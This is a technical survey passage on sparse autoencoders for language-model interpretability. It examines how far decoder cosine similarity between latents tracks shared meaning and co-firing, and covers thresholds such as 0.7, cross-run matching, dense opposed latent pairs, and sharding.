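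The saving from merging two latents also depends on the penalty. If both latents have decoder directions of length 1 and activation $h$, their activations add up to $2h$. A merged latent, with its decoder direction rescaled to length 1, needs an activation of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}\,h$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions. This is $1.41h$ if the directions are orthogonal and $2h$ if they are identical, so a penalty on the sum of activations gives no reason to merge the most obviously redundant latents. An SAE that limits the number of active latents would still benefit, because merging allows another latent to be active.

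Nanda's replication contains an exception to the claim that training removes duplicate encoders. About 60% of the 16,384 latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these rare latents, 97.5% had an encoder direction with a cosine above 0.95 to the group's mean, so any two of those had an encoder cosine of at least 0.8. Their decoders had no such common direction. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, learned almost the same shared encoder direction, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two means.

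A reply to the post points out that different biases may explain why some of these latents fired on inputs that did not activate others. Different biases do not explain why thousands of the latents had nearly the same encoder. Another commenter suggested that they were dying. A latent that contributes nothing useful reduces the penalty by firing as rarely as possible. Its encoder therefore moves towards a direction in which almost no activation vector exceeds the threshold, and all such latents may end up with the same one. Nothing in this process makes their decoder directions converge. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the process slows down before the latent is completely dead.

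Two observations fit this account. The SAE preserved 92% of the model's performance with the rare latents and still preserved 91% without them. When Nanda trained another SAE whose weights had to be orthogonal to the shared direction, a new group of rare latents formed around a different direction. Two other observations count against the account. The rare latents in his original SAE did not have the unusually negative biases that the commenter expected. They also began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion of the 2 billion training tokens, whereas dying latents should fire less and less often.

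If the latents with near-duplicate encoders were dying, sparsity would have aligned thousands of encoders without giving the latents a common meaning. Encoder cosine would then be a misleading measure of relatedness, which supports Zhang and Wang's preference for decoder cosine but not their reason for it. Whatever the cause, the near-duplicate encoders remained after training. The effect may be limited to latents that contribute little, and Nanda found far fewer of them when he trained SAEs on a two-layer model.

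Decoder cosine directly measures whether two latents write similar vectors, so that claim does not need the merging argument. The link between decoder cosine and similar explanations does not by itself show that encoder cosine would be a worse guide to meaning. Calling latents with similar decoder directions redundant is a stronger claim, because even if their decoder directions are identical, one latent can replace both only if a single encoder direction and bias can reproduce the sum of their activations. Zhang and Wang describe pairs with similar decoder directions that fire in different contexts, and replacing such a pair with one latent could lose the distinction between those contexts.

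## How well decoder cosine tracks meaning and firing

In November 2026, Suvorikova and colleagues published a proof that decoder cosine and activation similarity can be at opposite extremes. The proof consists of two constructions, each with two latents. Any link between the two measures is therefore an empirical fact about trained dictionaries.

### Two extremes that exact reconstruction allows

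Two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. In one construction, every activation vector is a multiple $zg$ of a single unit vector $g$, where $z$ is sometimes at most 2 and sometimes larger. Both latents have the decoder direction $g$. The first has activation $z$ when $z$ is at most 2 and is otherwise off, and the second has activation $z$ only when $z$ is above 2. At $z = 1.5$ the activations are 1.5 and 0, and at $z = 3$ they are 0 and 3. The reconstruction is exact because one latent always supplies $zg$.

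In the other construction, the activation vectors are $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. One latent has decoder direction $g_1$, the other has $g_2$, and both have activation $z$. The reconstruction is again exact, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

The proof allows a latent's activation to be any function of the input, but a real encoder is more limited. Its output before the ReLU changes linearly with $z$, so a latent whose activation equals $z$ below 2 would continue to equal $z$ above 2 instead of switching off. Adding a second coordinate solves this problem. Suppose the activation vectors are $(z, 1)$ in one context and $(z, -1)$ in another, with $z$ between 0 and 2. Two latents have the decoder direction (1, 0), a bias of −1, and encoder directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). On (1.5, 1), their values before the ReLU are 1.5 + 1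 − 1 = 1.5 and 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so only the first latent fires. On (1.5, −1), the two values swap. With one more latent per context to reconstruct the second coordinate, this ordinary SAE reconstructs every input exactly, and two of its latents have a decoder cosine of 1 but never fire together.

Dividing $zg$ between two latents does not increase the sparsity penalty, because only one is active at a time and its activation is no larger than a single latent's would be. But merging two orthogonal latents that always have the same activation would lower the penalty. Trained dictionaries should therefore contain more close pairs that rarely fire together than orthogonal pairs that always fire together.

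### Decoder cosine and similar explanations

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang tested whether latents with similar decoder directions also have similar explanations. They used 136 dictionaries of seven designs, trained on small language models such as GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. A language model explained each latent from eight-token windows around its peak activations, and a second model, Sentence-BERT, turned each explanation into a vector of 384 numbers. Zhang and Wang measured how similar two explanations were by the cosine between their vectors, and compared this with the decoder cosine for 95,206 pairs of latents.

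Average explanation similarity rose steadily with decoder cosine. The Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of values are ranked, was 0.42 over all pairs. It was also positive in 130 of the 136 dictionaries taken separately, with a median of about 0.43, so the overall correlation was not produced by pooling the dictionaries. Pooling could have produced one if, for example, some dictionaries had both larger cosines and more uniform explanations. Windows of 16, 32 and 64 tokens gave the same trend.

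To see what 0.42 means for a single decision, suppose someone has two pairs of latents and picks the one with the higher decoder cosine as the one with the more similar explanations. If the two measures depend on each other in the way that jointly normal variables do, a Spearman correlation $r_s$ corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

$$r = 2 \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi r_s}{6}\Big) \approx 0.44,$$

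and the choice is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

Guessing would be right half the time, so decoder cosine helps, but it picks the wrong pair in more than a third of cases.

Researchers look at the closest pairs more often than at arbitrary ones, and cosine is a better guide to how similar the explanations are for those pairs. Under the same assumption of normality, a pair in the top 1% by decoder cosine would have more similar explanations than a randomly chosen pair about 80% of the time. About one in ten of these top pairs would still have less similar explanations than the median pair. These figures are rough because the assumption is least reliable at the extremes.

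These results also depend on which pairs Zhang and Wang sampled. The 95,206 pairs amount to about 700 per dictionary, whereas a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million. Zhang and Wang say only that they chose pairs with "sufficiently distinct decoder directions". The sample was probably not purely random, because they compare pairs with a cosine above 0.7 to pairs below 0.3. Even if every latent in such a dictionary had ten neighbours with a cosine above 0.7, 700 random pairs would include fewer than one pair that close on average. If they deliberately included many close pairs, the correlation is probably higher than it would be among random pairs, because a wider spread of cosines makes a trend easier to detect. The top 1% of their sample would then also differ from the top 1% of a dictionary.

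The wording of the explanations could also distort the result. Language models tend to describe latents in stock phrases, and two explanations that both begin with "words related to" look somewhat alike whatever follows. A phrase shared by every explanation would raise all the similarities without creating a correlation, but phrases that vary with the type of latent could create one. Latents that fire on many kinds of text may all receive vague descriptions, such as "common words and punctuation", and latents that contribute a large share of the total activation also have more close neighbours. Together, these tendencies would link decoder cosine to explanation similarity even if no close pair shared a specific meaning.

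In Zhang and Wang's main experiment, a language model ranked three texts by a latent's activation, using only the latent's explanation. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of activation and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The explanations of the most active latents are only slightly worse, so vague wording is unlikely to account for the whole correlation. Comparing only pairs with similar shares of activation would settle the question.

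The same scores show that many explanations are incomplete or wrong. Random labelling errors weaken a correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger than measured. If half the variation in explanation similarity were noise, the underlying correlation would be about 0.62 instead of 0.44, and the choice between two pairs would be right 71% of the time. Other errors are systematic. An explainer that is given eight tokens around each peak may describe two latents for "bank" identically, even though one fires in financial texts and the other in texts about rivers. If their decoder directions are close because both write information about the word itself, the study would count the pair as a success, but a person who read longer passages might not.

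### Decoder cosine and firing together

Decoder cosine can also be compared with activation similarity, which doesn't require explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports this comparison for two dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the coefficient of determination ($R^2$) between decoder cosine and activation similarity was 0.87. If this comes from a straight-line fit, the correlation is about 0.93, far stronger than the link with explanations. It is this strong even though the comparison leaves out pairs with lower cosines, and restricting the range of one variable usually weakens a correlation.

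The result covers only pairs with high cosines, so it supports inferring similar firing from a high cosine, but not different firing from a low one. The two dictionaries form about 1.2 million pairs, and nearly all of them must have cosines below 0.5, since each latent has at most a few close counterparts. The omitted pairs include any latents that fire together but write in different directions. This hardly mattered for the researchers' purpose, which was to match latents that were already close.

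It also matters that the two latents in each pair came from different dictionaries. If two SAEs learn the same feature separately, nothing in training keeps their latents from firing on the same tokens. Within one dictionary, training for sparsity tends to divide a feature's tokens between latents, as in splitting. An $R^2$ measured across dictionaries may therefore be much higher than within one. Small dictionaries probably widen the difference, because they leave little room for splitting.

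Zhang and Wang found a looser connection when they compared latents within the same dictionary. On average across SAEs, 21.5% of the pairs with closely aligned decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent also fired at most of the positions where the other did. A high cosine between two latents in the same dictionary therefore does not show how much their firing overlaps.

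Activation similarity also depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues tested how much by training five SAEs from different random starts on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories, and comparing them on stories about animals and stories about family. Their method spreads each latent's share of the activation over the latents of another dictionary, favouring those with similar activations, then measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch was 2.6% higher on family stories. The assigned shares differed significantly between the topics in 91 of 120 tests, so individual correspondences were less stable than the small average difference suggests. In three larger models, including GPT-2 small, the average difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero with ten random starts. The overall link between directions and firing may therefore hold across different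 kinds of text even when the link for a particular pair of latents does not.

### Finding the same latent in two training runs

Decoder cosine is most naturally used to decide whether two SAEs have learned the same latent. An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so a researcher who trains an SAE twice must first work out which latents correspond across the two runs.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers matched latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine, once using decoder directions and once using encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both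 runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good explanations, so a latent without a match is not necessarily meaningless.

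Requiring the encoder and decoder matchings to agree rules out pairs of latents that have the same output but different triggers. But agreement means little unless the cosines are also high. Each SAE's decoder starts out as a copy of its encoder, so before any training the two matchings would agree on every latent, at cosines of around 0.16 that chance alone produces in 768 dimensions.

Paulo and Belrose illustrate the result with explanations of matched latents. At a cosine of 0.97, both latents respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often", and at 0.75 both respond to percent signs. At 0.44, one responds to abbreviated names in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. The way Paulo and Belrose selected these examples exaggerates the contrast. Above 0.7 they picked pairs in which both explanations scored well, and below 0.7 they picked pairs in which one scored well and the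 other badly. A bad explanation is unlikely to match a good one, even if the latents are related.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *Position*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, matched the latents of two runs by decoder cosine, and sorted the matched pairs into five groups. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each latent from the ten passages that activated it most. A language model then rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10.

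| Decoder cosine of matched pair | Number of pairs | Average rating of 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The lowest two groups serve as a baseline, because random directions would have nearest neighbours about as close. Pairs with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58 are far more similar than chance would produce, yet their average rating is closer to that baseline than to the top group's. Stock phrases should matter less here than in Zhang and Wang's study, since a model that reads both explanations can ignore the wording they share. With only 20 rated pairs per group, the averages are imprecise, but the gap between 4.12 and 8.28 is unlikely to be due to sampling alone. It is less clear from the ratings where, between 0.34 and 1, explanations begin to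 agree, because the top group covers a wide range and contains 83% of the pairs.

These results concern each latent's best available match in another run, so they do not carry over directly to two latents in the same dictionary. A cosine of 0.9 between latents from different runs suggests that both runs learned the same unit. Within a single run, it means that training kept two units where one might have been enough, and the difference between them may be what made both useful.

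Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose about how reproducible latents are. They report an average matched cosine of about 0.82 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, and 0.47 for standard ReLU SAEs. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose instead found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7 in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size, though that test ignored encoder directions.

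Differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and kept the one with the most consistent latents. For TopK on Pythia, this was the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents per token. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents two runs have in common falls as the number of active latents or the size of the dictionary grows. Averaging over all latents also lowers the score of a design with many dead latents, whose directions are unlikely to match across runs, and Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had more dead latents.

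Matched cosine also tends to be higher for latents that fire more often. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, it averaged 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 26,700 times. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest latents were the least likely to have counterparts, although some unmatched latents fired more often than typical shared ones. A rare latent may have a low matched cosine only because neither training run included enough examples to learn its direction precisely.

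An SAE with spare capacity can also learn real features and still match another run poorly. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. The best match for each true feature had an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between two runs was only 0.77. More than one latent could acceptably represent each feature, and the runs kept different surplus latents. Agreement between runs therefore understated how well each SAE had recovered the features.

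One-to-one matching also hides cases where two latents correspond only in part. In Suvorikova and colleagues' experiment on family stories, two latents from different runs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigned almost 99% of the first latent's activation share to the second, but this covered only about 55% of the second's share. The first latent was nearly contained in the second, as one would expect if it were narrower. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a single value cannot represent this relation.

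### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

Several of these studies count two latents as the same or redundant when their decoder cosine reaches 0.7. They chose this threshold in different ways, and only one linked it to a measured effect.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* bases its cosine threshold of 0.7 on reconstruction error. The researchers added each latent from a 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary to a 768-latent one and recorded whether reconstruction improved. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7 tended to improve it, while those with a closer match tended to make it worse because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

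A short calculation suggests why the change should come near 0.7. Let $r$ be the smaller dictionary's error on some input, and let the new latent contribute $h d$, where $d$ has length 1. Adding the latent changes the squared error to

$$\lVert r - h d \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2h\,(r \cdot d) + h^2,$$

which is an improvement only if $r \cdot d > h/2$. More than half of the new latent's contribution must therefore be missing from the existing reconstruction. Suppose the smaller dictionary has one relevant latent, with a cosine of $c$ to $d$, and it fires at the strength that best approximates $hd$. It then already supplies $c^2 h$ along $d$ and leaves $(1 - c^2)h$ missing. This is more than half if $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

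The calculation assumes that only one existing latent contributes along $d$. If four latents at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 0.4 with $d$, together they can supply 4 × 0.16 = 64% of the contribution. Adding the new latent then makes the reconstruction worse, even though its closest match has a cosine of only 0.4. This may be why the researchers found a lower threshold, 0.4, when they repeated the experiment on Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. With so many latents, several are more likely to contribute along $d$ together. Whatever the reason, this experiment is the best support for a threshold of 0.7 in GPT-2, but its results also show that the threshold does not transfer to another model and its SAEs.

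Paulo and Belrose (2025) already used a cutoff of 0.7 in the first version of their paper, released in January. They justify it by noting that matched cosines form a high group and a low group. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average cosine of 0.72, and pairs on which they disagreed had an average of 0.33. A cutoff between two well-separated groups is reasonable, but 0.7 is almost equal to the higher average, so many of the pairs on which both matchings agree must fall below it. Their figure of 42% shared latents is therefore cautious, and a cutoff of 0.5 would have given a higher one.

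Zhang and Wang take their cosine cutoff of 0.7 from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. They checked cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9 to see whether their finding about redundancy among the most active latents depended on the choice. This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether pairs above 0.7 are redundant in any sense beyond their geometry. They apply the same cutoff to GPT-2 and Gemma dictionaries, although the reconstruction experiments gave 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

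There is also a geometric argument for a cutoff in this region. A direction's squared cosines with any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so no latent can have a cosine above 0.71 with each of two orthogonal latents. With a lower cutoff, a latent could count as "the same" as two latents whose directions are orthogonal. The usual cutoff of 0.7 is just below this limit, and two latents that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can have a cosine of −0.02 with each other. Guaranteeing a cosine of at least 0.7 between any two latents matched to the same third one would require a cutoff of at least 0.92.

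Neither geometry nor reconstruction error provides a cutoff for when two latents share a meaning. A general latent and one that absorbs it at equal strength have a cosine of 0.71, so they would count as the same under the usual cutoff of 0.7, although one feature is more specific than the other. Studies of explanations don't provide a cutoff either. Zhang and Wang found that the similarity of explanations rises steadily with cosine, which gives no reason to draw a line at 0.7, and Song and colleagues put everything from 0.58 to 1 in one group. Rating many pairs in narrow cosine bands between 0.5 and 0.9, separately for each model and type of SAE, would show whether there is a natural boundary.

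## Similar directions with different or unrelated triggers

Some latents have nearly parallel decoder directions but explanations with nothing in common. The latents in such a pair may be unrelated, in which case the cosine is misleading, or they may be related in a way that neither explanation describes. Distinguishing these possibilities requires another measurement, such as how often each latent fires.

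### The most extreme pairs in two dictionaries

In 2025, researchers calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary has 16,384 latents, and the largest cosine among that many random directions would be about 0.12. The largest values in the trained dictionaries were close to 1 and −1, and many of the pairs with these values looked unrelated.

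| Layer | Decoder cosine | Explanation of one latent | Explanation of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | Weather and outdoor conditions | Scientific terminology and data analysis |
| 10 | 0.90 | Modal verbs | Java interfaces |
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases or titles | Measurements and quantities |
| 10 | −0.96 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies |
| 20 | 0.92 | Research methods and technologies | Code for threads and user interfaces |
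| 20 | 0.83 | The word "the" | The word "the" |
| 20 | −0.99 | The beginning of a text | Technical and programming terms |
| 20 | −0.99 | The beginning of a document or section | Verbs, often in medical or technical texts |

The explanations for layer 10 seem to belong to other latents, so they may not show that two latents with a cosine of 0.9 can have nothing in common. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations and statistics for individual latents, gives the same weather explanation for the latent with the same number, 6802, at layer 20. That explanation fits the layer-20 latent, which most strongly raises the scores of "weather" and "rain". The explanation about measurements also fits latent 7357 at layer 20, for which Neuronpedia lists "kg" and "kilogram" among the words it promotes most.

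The two dictionaries come from separate training runs, so latents with the same number have no connection, and it is very unlikely that two of them would receive identical explanations by chance. Neuronpedia also describes the supposed weather latent's partner, latent 12291 at layer 10, as responding to web development code, not scientific terminology. The list for layer 10 was therefore probably compiled with the explanations for layer 20. Its cosines can still be correct, since they depend only on the weights, but the list is not evidence of whether the latents are related.

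The explanations for layer 20 appear to be attached to the right latents, and the most aligned pairs there make more sense. Four of the ten closest pairs have clearly related explanations: one pair is for "the", two are for programming syntax, and one is for numbers. A fifth pair, with a cosine of 0.77, consists of a latent for "to" and one for modal verbs such as "can" and "might". These words differ in meaning, but a verb in its base form usually follows all of them. The latents may therefore write similar information about the next word, which an explanation that describes only the triggers would miss.

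### Rare latents and dense latents

Very rare latents could produce close pairs with unrelated explanations, because an explainer has few texts to work from. Latent 12291 is not that rare, since according to Neuronpedia it fires on 0.349% of tokens, or about 16,500 times in a sample of 4.7 million. Its partner could still be rare or dead, as in the Gemma Scope pairs with cosine similarity above 0.97 described earlier, so both frequencies matter. The very rare latents in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* are a poor comparison for these pairs, because they shared an encoder direction but not a decoder direction.

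At layer 20, the ten most opposed pairs have cosines between −0.96 and −0.99, while the ten most aligned pairs range from 0.92 down to 0.75. Random directions would give similar extremes on both sides, so something in the model or in SAE training must produce almost exactly opposite directions more readily than almost identical ones.

One member of the most opposed pair, latent 6631, fires on 48.8% of tokens in the sample on Neuronpedia. The site lists four automatic explanations for it: proper nouns, the beginning of a text, code or technical instructions, and "The Future". At most one of these can be a good summary of a latent that is active on about 2.3 million tokens. An explainer that reads only the texts with the highest activations covers a tiny and perhaps unusual part of them. The latent's direct effect on the next token is no more informative. It raises its top word by 0.26 per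 unit of activation, whereas the layer-20 weather latent raises "weather" by 2.49.

### Opposed latents that encode one axis

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, investigated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They found that these dense latents tend to form pairs with opposite directions. The reason is that a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose a model represents some quantity $z$, which can be positive or negative, along a direction $v$ of length 1. One latent can write $v$ with activation $\max(z, 0)$, and another can write $-v$ with activation $\max(-z, 0)$. Together they contribute

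$$\max(z,0)\,v - \max(-z,0)\,v = z\,v,$$

which is correct for either sign. At $z = 3$ the activations are 3 and 0, and at $z = -2$ they are 0 and 2. The latents never fire together, and both their decoder cosine and their encoder cosine are −1. A single latent could cover the whole axis only if a large bias kept it active on every token and the shared offset removed the surplus.

To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues give each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

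$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

The score is close to 1 if some other latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked the cosines separately and found no such pairs among the high scores. Most dense latents, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in SAEs that select the $k$ largest activations.

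A further experiment suggests that the pairs reflect the model rather than a flaw in training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents, but an SAE trained after removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents still learned them. Activations in the dense latents' subspace therefore lead an SAE to learn dense latents, although this does not show that each axis corresponds to a single feature. Sun and colleagues think that some dense latents may combine several sparse features, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

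In the pairs that could be explained, the two triggers often made sense only in relation to each other. In one pair at layer 2, one latent fired on words with substantial meaning, while the other fired on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". A pair at layer 25 tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing that pair's axis lowered the uncertainty, an effect that a list of topics would not reveal.

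Some pairs in the middle layers have triggers that change from one text to the next. In one text, latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino and on the search for a buyer. In another, they fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the axis marks which of the ideas in the current text is active. A language model gave specific explanations of latent 7541, such as a particular series of novels or rock band, when it was shown passages from a single text. Its explanations were vague when the passages came from different texts, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

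To test this idea, Sun and colleagues pushed Gemma 2 2B's activations towards one latent of a pair or the other and let the model continue a text. A second language model judged which latent's activating passages the continuation resembled. For latents 7541 and 2009, it found only 4% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, but 71% when they came from other texts. The pair therefore influences what the model writes about, but in a way that depends on the text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could still represent some general property that is hard to put into words. Either way, separate explanations of the two latents would look unrelated even though the latents belong to one axis.

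The opposed pair at layer 20, latents 6631 and 8684, may be of this kind. Latent 6631 fires often enough that a high antipodality score would be typical. If its score is above 0.9, its partner must be latent 8684, because a score that high requires a decoder cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, and no other latent has one with latent 6631. A latent with a cosine above 0.9 to latent 6631 would appear with it in the list of the ten most aligned pairs, which extends down to 0.75 and includes neither 6631 nor 8684. Another latent with a cosine below −0.9 to latent 6631 would have a cosine of at least 0.84 with latent 8684, since the cosine between 6631 and 8684 is −0.992, so that pair would also be in the list.

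This makes an axis the most likely explanation for the pair but doesn't establish it. Most dense latents have an opposite, but that doesn't mean most opposed latents are dense. The encoder cosine would test this directly. If it is also close to −1, the two latents detect and write opposite values of one quantity, regardless of their explanations. The vague explanations for the other nine opposed pairs at layer 20 fit the same interpretation, but on their own they are weak evidence for it.

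### Sharding: one direction, two triggers

Latents with a high positive cosine similarity can also have different triggers. Zhang and Wang use "sharding" for pairs of latents that write nearly the same direction but have dissimilar encoders and fire in different contexts. In their hypothetical example, a single latent could write a colour direction whenever colour is relevant, but an SAE might instead learn separate latents for colour in different kinds of sentence. Each latent's explanation would then include the sentence type, which has nothing to do with what the latents write. Sharding resembles splitting, except that the contexts need not be meaningful subdivisions of the concept.

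Their worked example comes from an SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents, 80 of which are active on each token. One latent fires on the definite article "the", and the other fires on possessives, such as "whose" and the ending "'s". The two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. In 192 passages from Wikipedia articles, the article latent fired 316 times and the possessive latent 57 times. They fired together on only 7 tokens, which is 2% of the tokens on which at least one of them was active.

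Seven is a small number, but it is more than we would expect if the latents were independent. If every passage had the maximum length of 128 tokens, independent latents with these frequencies would fire together about 0.7 times. Shorter passages would raise the expected number, but they would have to be very short to raise it to seven. The triggers are therefore mostly separate, but not completely.

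To test whether the two directions have similar effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 short prompts, such as "His ultimate" and "The campaign's central", and kept the 18 in which neither latent was active on the last token. They then added each decoder direction, scaled to 5% of the activation vector's typical length, to the vector at that token and measured the change in the score for "aim" as the next word. The article direction raised the score by 0.56 on average and increased it in 15 of the 18 prompts. The possessive direction raised it by 0.61 on average and increased it in 16. For comparison, they also added the directions of two other latents that fired about as often but had decoder cosines below 0.1 with the originals. The original pair raised the score by 0.47 more on average than the comparison pair, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.60.

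Zhang and Wang also report a cosine of 0.94 between the effects of the two directions, calculated from two lists of 18 changes in the score of one word, not from changes in the model's whole output. The cosine does not subtract the averages, so two lists of mostly positive numbers would have a high cosine even if they varied independently from prompt to prompt. With the reported averages and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, independent lists would have a cosine of about 0.79. Zhang and Wang also fixed the prompts after an exploratory search identified "aim" as the target, so the effects on other words may be less similar.

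The comparison with the control latents is better evidence that the two directions share an effect, at least on this word. A shared effect also makes grammatical sense, because "the", "whose" and "'s" all introduce a noun phrase, and "aim" is a noun that fits the prompts. It would therefore be wrong to call the latents unrelated, although someone who read only the explanations "definite articles" and "possessives" could easily miss that both may help predict a noun.

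### How often close latents fire apart

Zhang and Wang also measured how much the firings of close latents overlap in five collections of SAEs. They considered pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in which both latents fired at least 20 times, and sorted them by the share of each latent's firings that coincided with the other's. For comparison, they matched some of these pairs to pairs from the same SAE with cosines below 0.3 and similar firing counts.

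| Overlap of firings | All close pairs | Matched close pairs | Matched pairs with cosines below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.5% | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| One largely within the other | 15.3% | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Nearly identical | 29.9% | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 34.9% | 16.7% |

A pair counted as largely separate if both latents fired together on at most 10% of the tokens where either fired, and on at most 20% of the tokens where each one fired. The table shows that separate firing is normal for latents with dissimilar directions and much less common for close ones, so it is not evidence of sharding by itself. By contrast, nearly identical or nested firings are about 13 times as common among the matched close pairs as among the comparison pairs.

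The 21.5% also includes cases other than sharding. Zhang and Wang associate absorption with nested firings, but when absorption is complete, the two latents never fire together, so the pair would count as largely separate. Nested firings fit partial absorption, in which the general latent still fires weakly, or a dictionary that has one latent for a category and another for a special case of it.

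In another set of SAEs, they looked for pairs that met a stricter definition of sharding. The decoder cosine had to be at least 0.7, the encoder cosine had to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.45 below the decoder cosine, and the two latents had to fire mostly separately. About 3% of close pairs qualified, and the share was similar in SAEs with few and with many active latents per token. The samples differ, but the gap between 3% and 21.5% suggests that most close latents that fire separately don't have very dissimilar encoders.

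To test whether the separate triggers were related, Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, compare up to eight activating passages for each latent. They ran each pair twice, reversing the order of the latents the second time, and withheld the cosine. Both judgments classified 15.8% of the close pairs with separate firings as two subclasses of a common category. For 51.4%, at least one judgment found the passages insufficient. Among the pairs the model could assess both times, it therefore classified about a third as subclasses of one category.

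In a pair from Pythia-160M with a decoder cosine of 0.76, one latent responds to "they" and the other to "he" and "she". The two never fired together in a new sample of text. In a pair from Gemma 2 2B with a cosine of 0.79, both latents respond to forms of the verb "be", perhaps in different grammatical roles. Like the articles and possessives, the latents in each pair have different triggers, but their connection is obvious from reading the texts they respond to side by side.

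The comparison with low-cosine pairs is less conclusive. In matched samples, the model identified a common category in 13.3% of the close pairs and 3.3% of the others. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 30 pairs each, which would mean four pairs against one. The remaining close pairs may still be related. For many of them, the passages were too few or too unclear to judge. Two latents could also be related without a common category of triggers, for example by sharing an effect that is not visible in the words that activate them.

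### The most active latents

Close pairs are more common among dominant latents, those with the largest share of the total activation. In 71.5% of the SAEs that Zhang and Wang tested, the most dominant quarter had more close neighbours than average. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant latents had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with another latent in the top quarter.

The ten most dominant latents also formed an average of 4.7 close pairs among themselves. Two or three latents can form at most three pairs, so this average must come from a minority of SAEs with larger clusters. The typical standard SAE may have far fewer than 4.7 close pairs among its top latents. The counts include only positive cosines, so opposed pairs, such as the axes that Sun and colleagues describe, do not inflate them.

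Sharding would produce the lower encoder cosines noted earlier for close dominant pairs, but so would other causes of different triggers. If sharding is responsible, it matters in practice because these latents supply much of the reconstruction. A researcher who traces an output back to the latent for "the" might conclude that articles are responsible, when a possessive latent also contributes the same direction to the output in other sentences.

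### Measurements that separate the cases

A few more measurements can distinguish most of these pairs. The table lists the expected results for clear cases, but real pairs may combine several of these cases.

| Kind of pair | Firing frequency | Overlap of firings | Encoder cosine | Activating texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends of one axis | Often above 10% for both | Almost none | Near −1 | A contrast, sometimes visible only within one document |
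| Shards | Often high, but not always | Little | Far below the decoder cosine | Different contexts for the same output |
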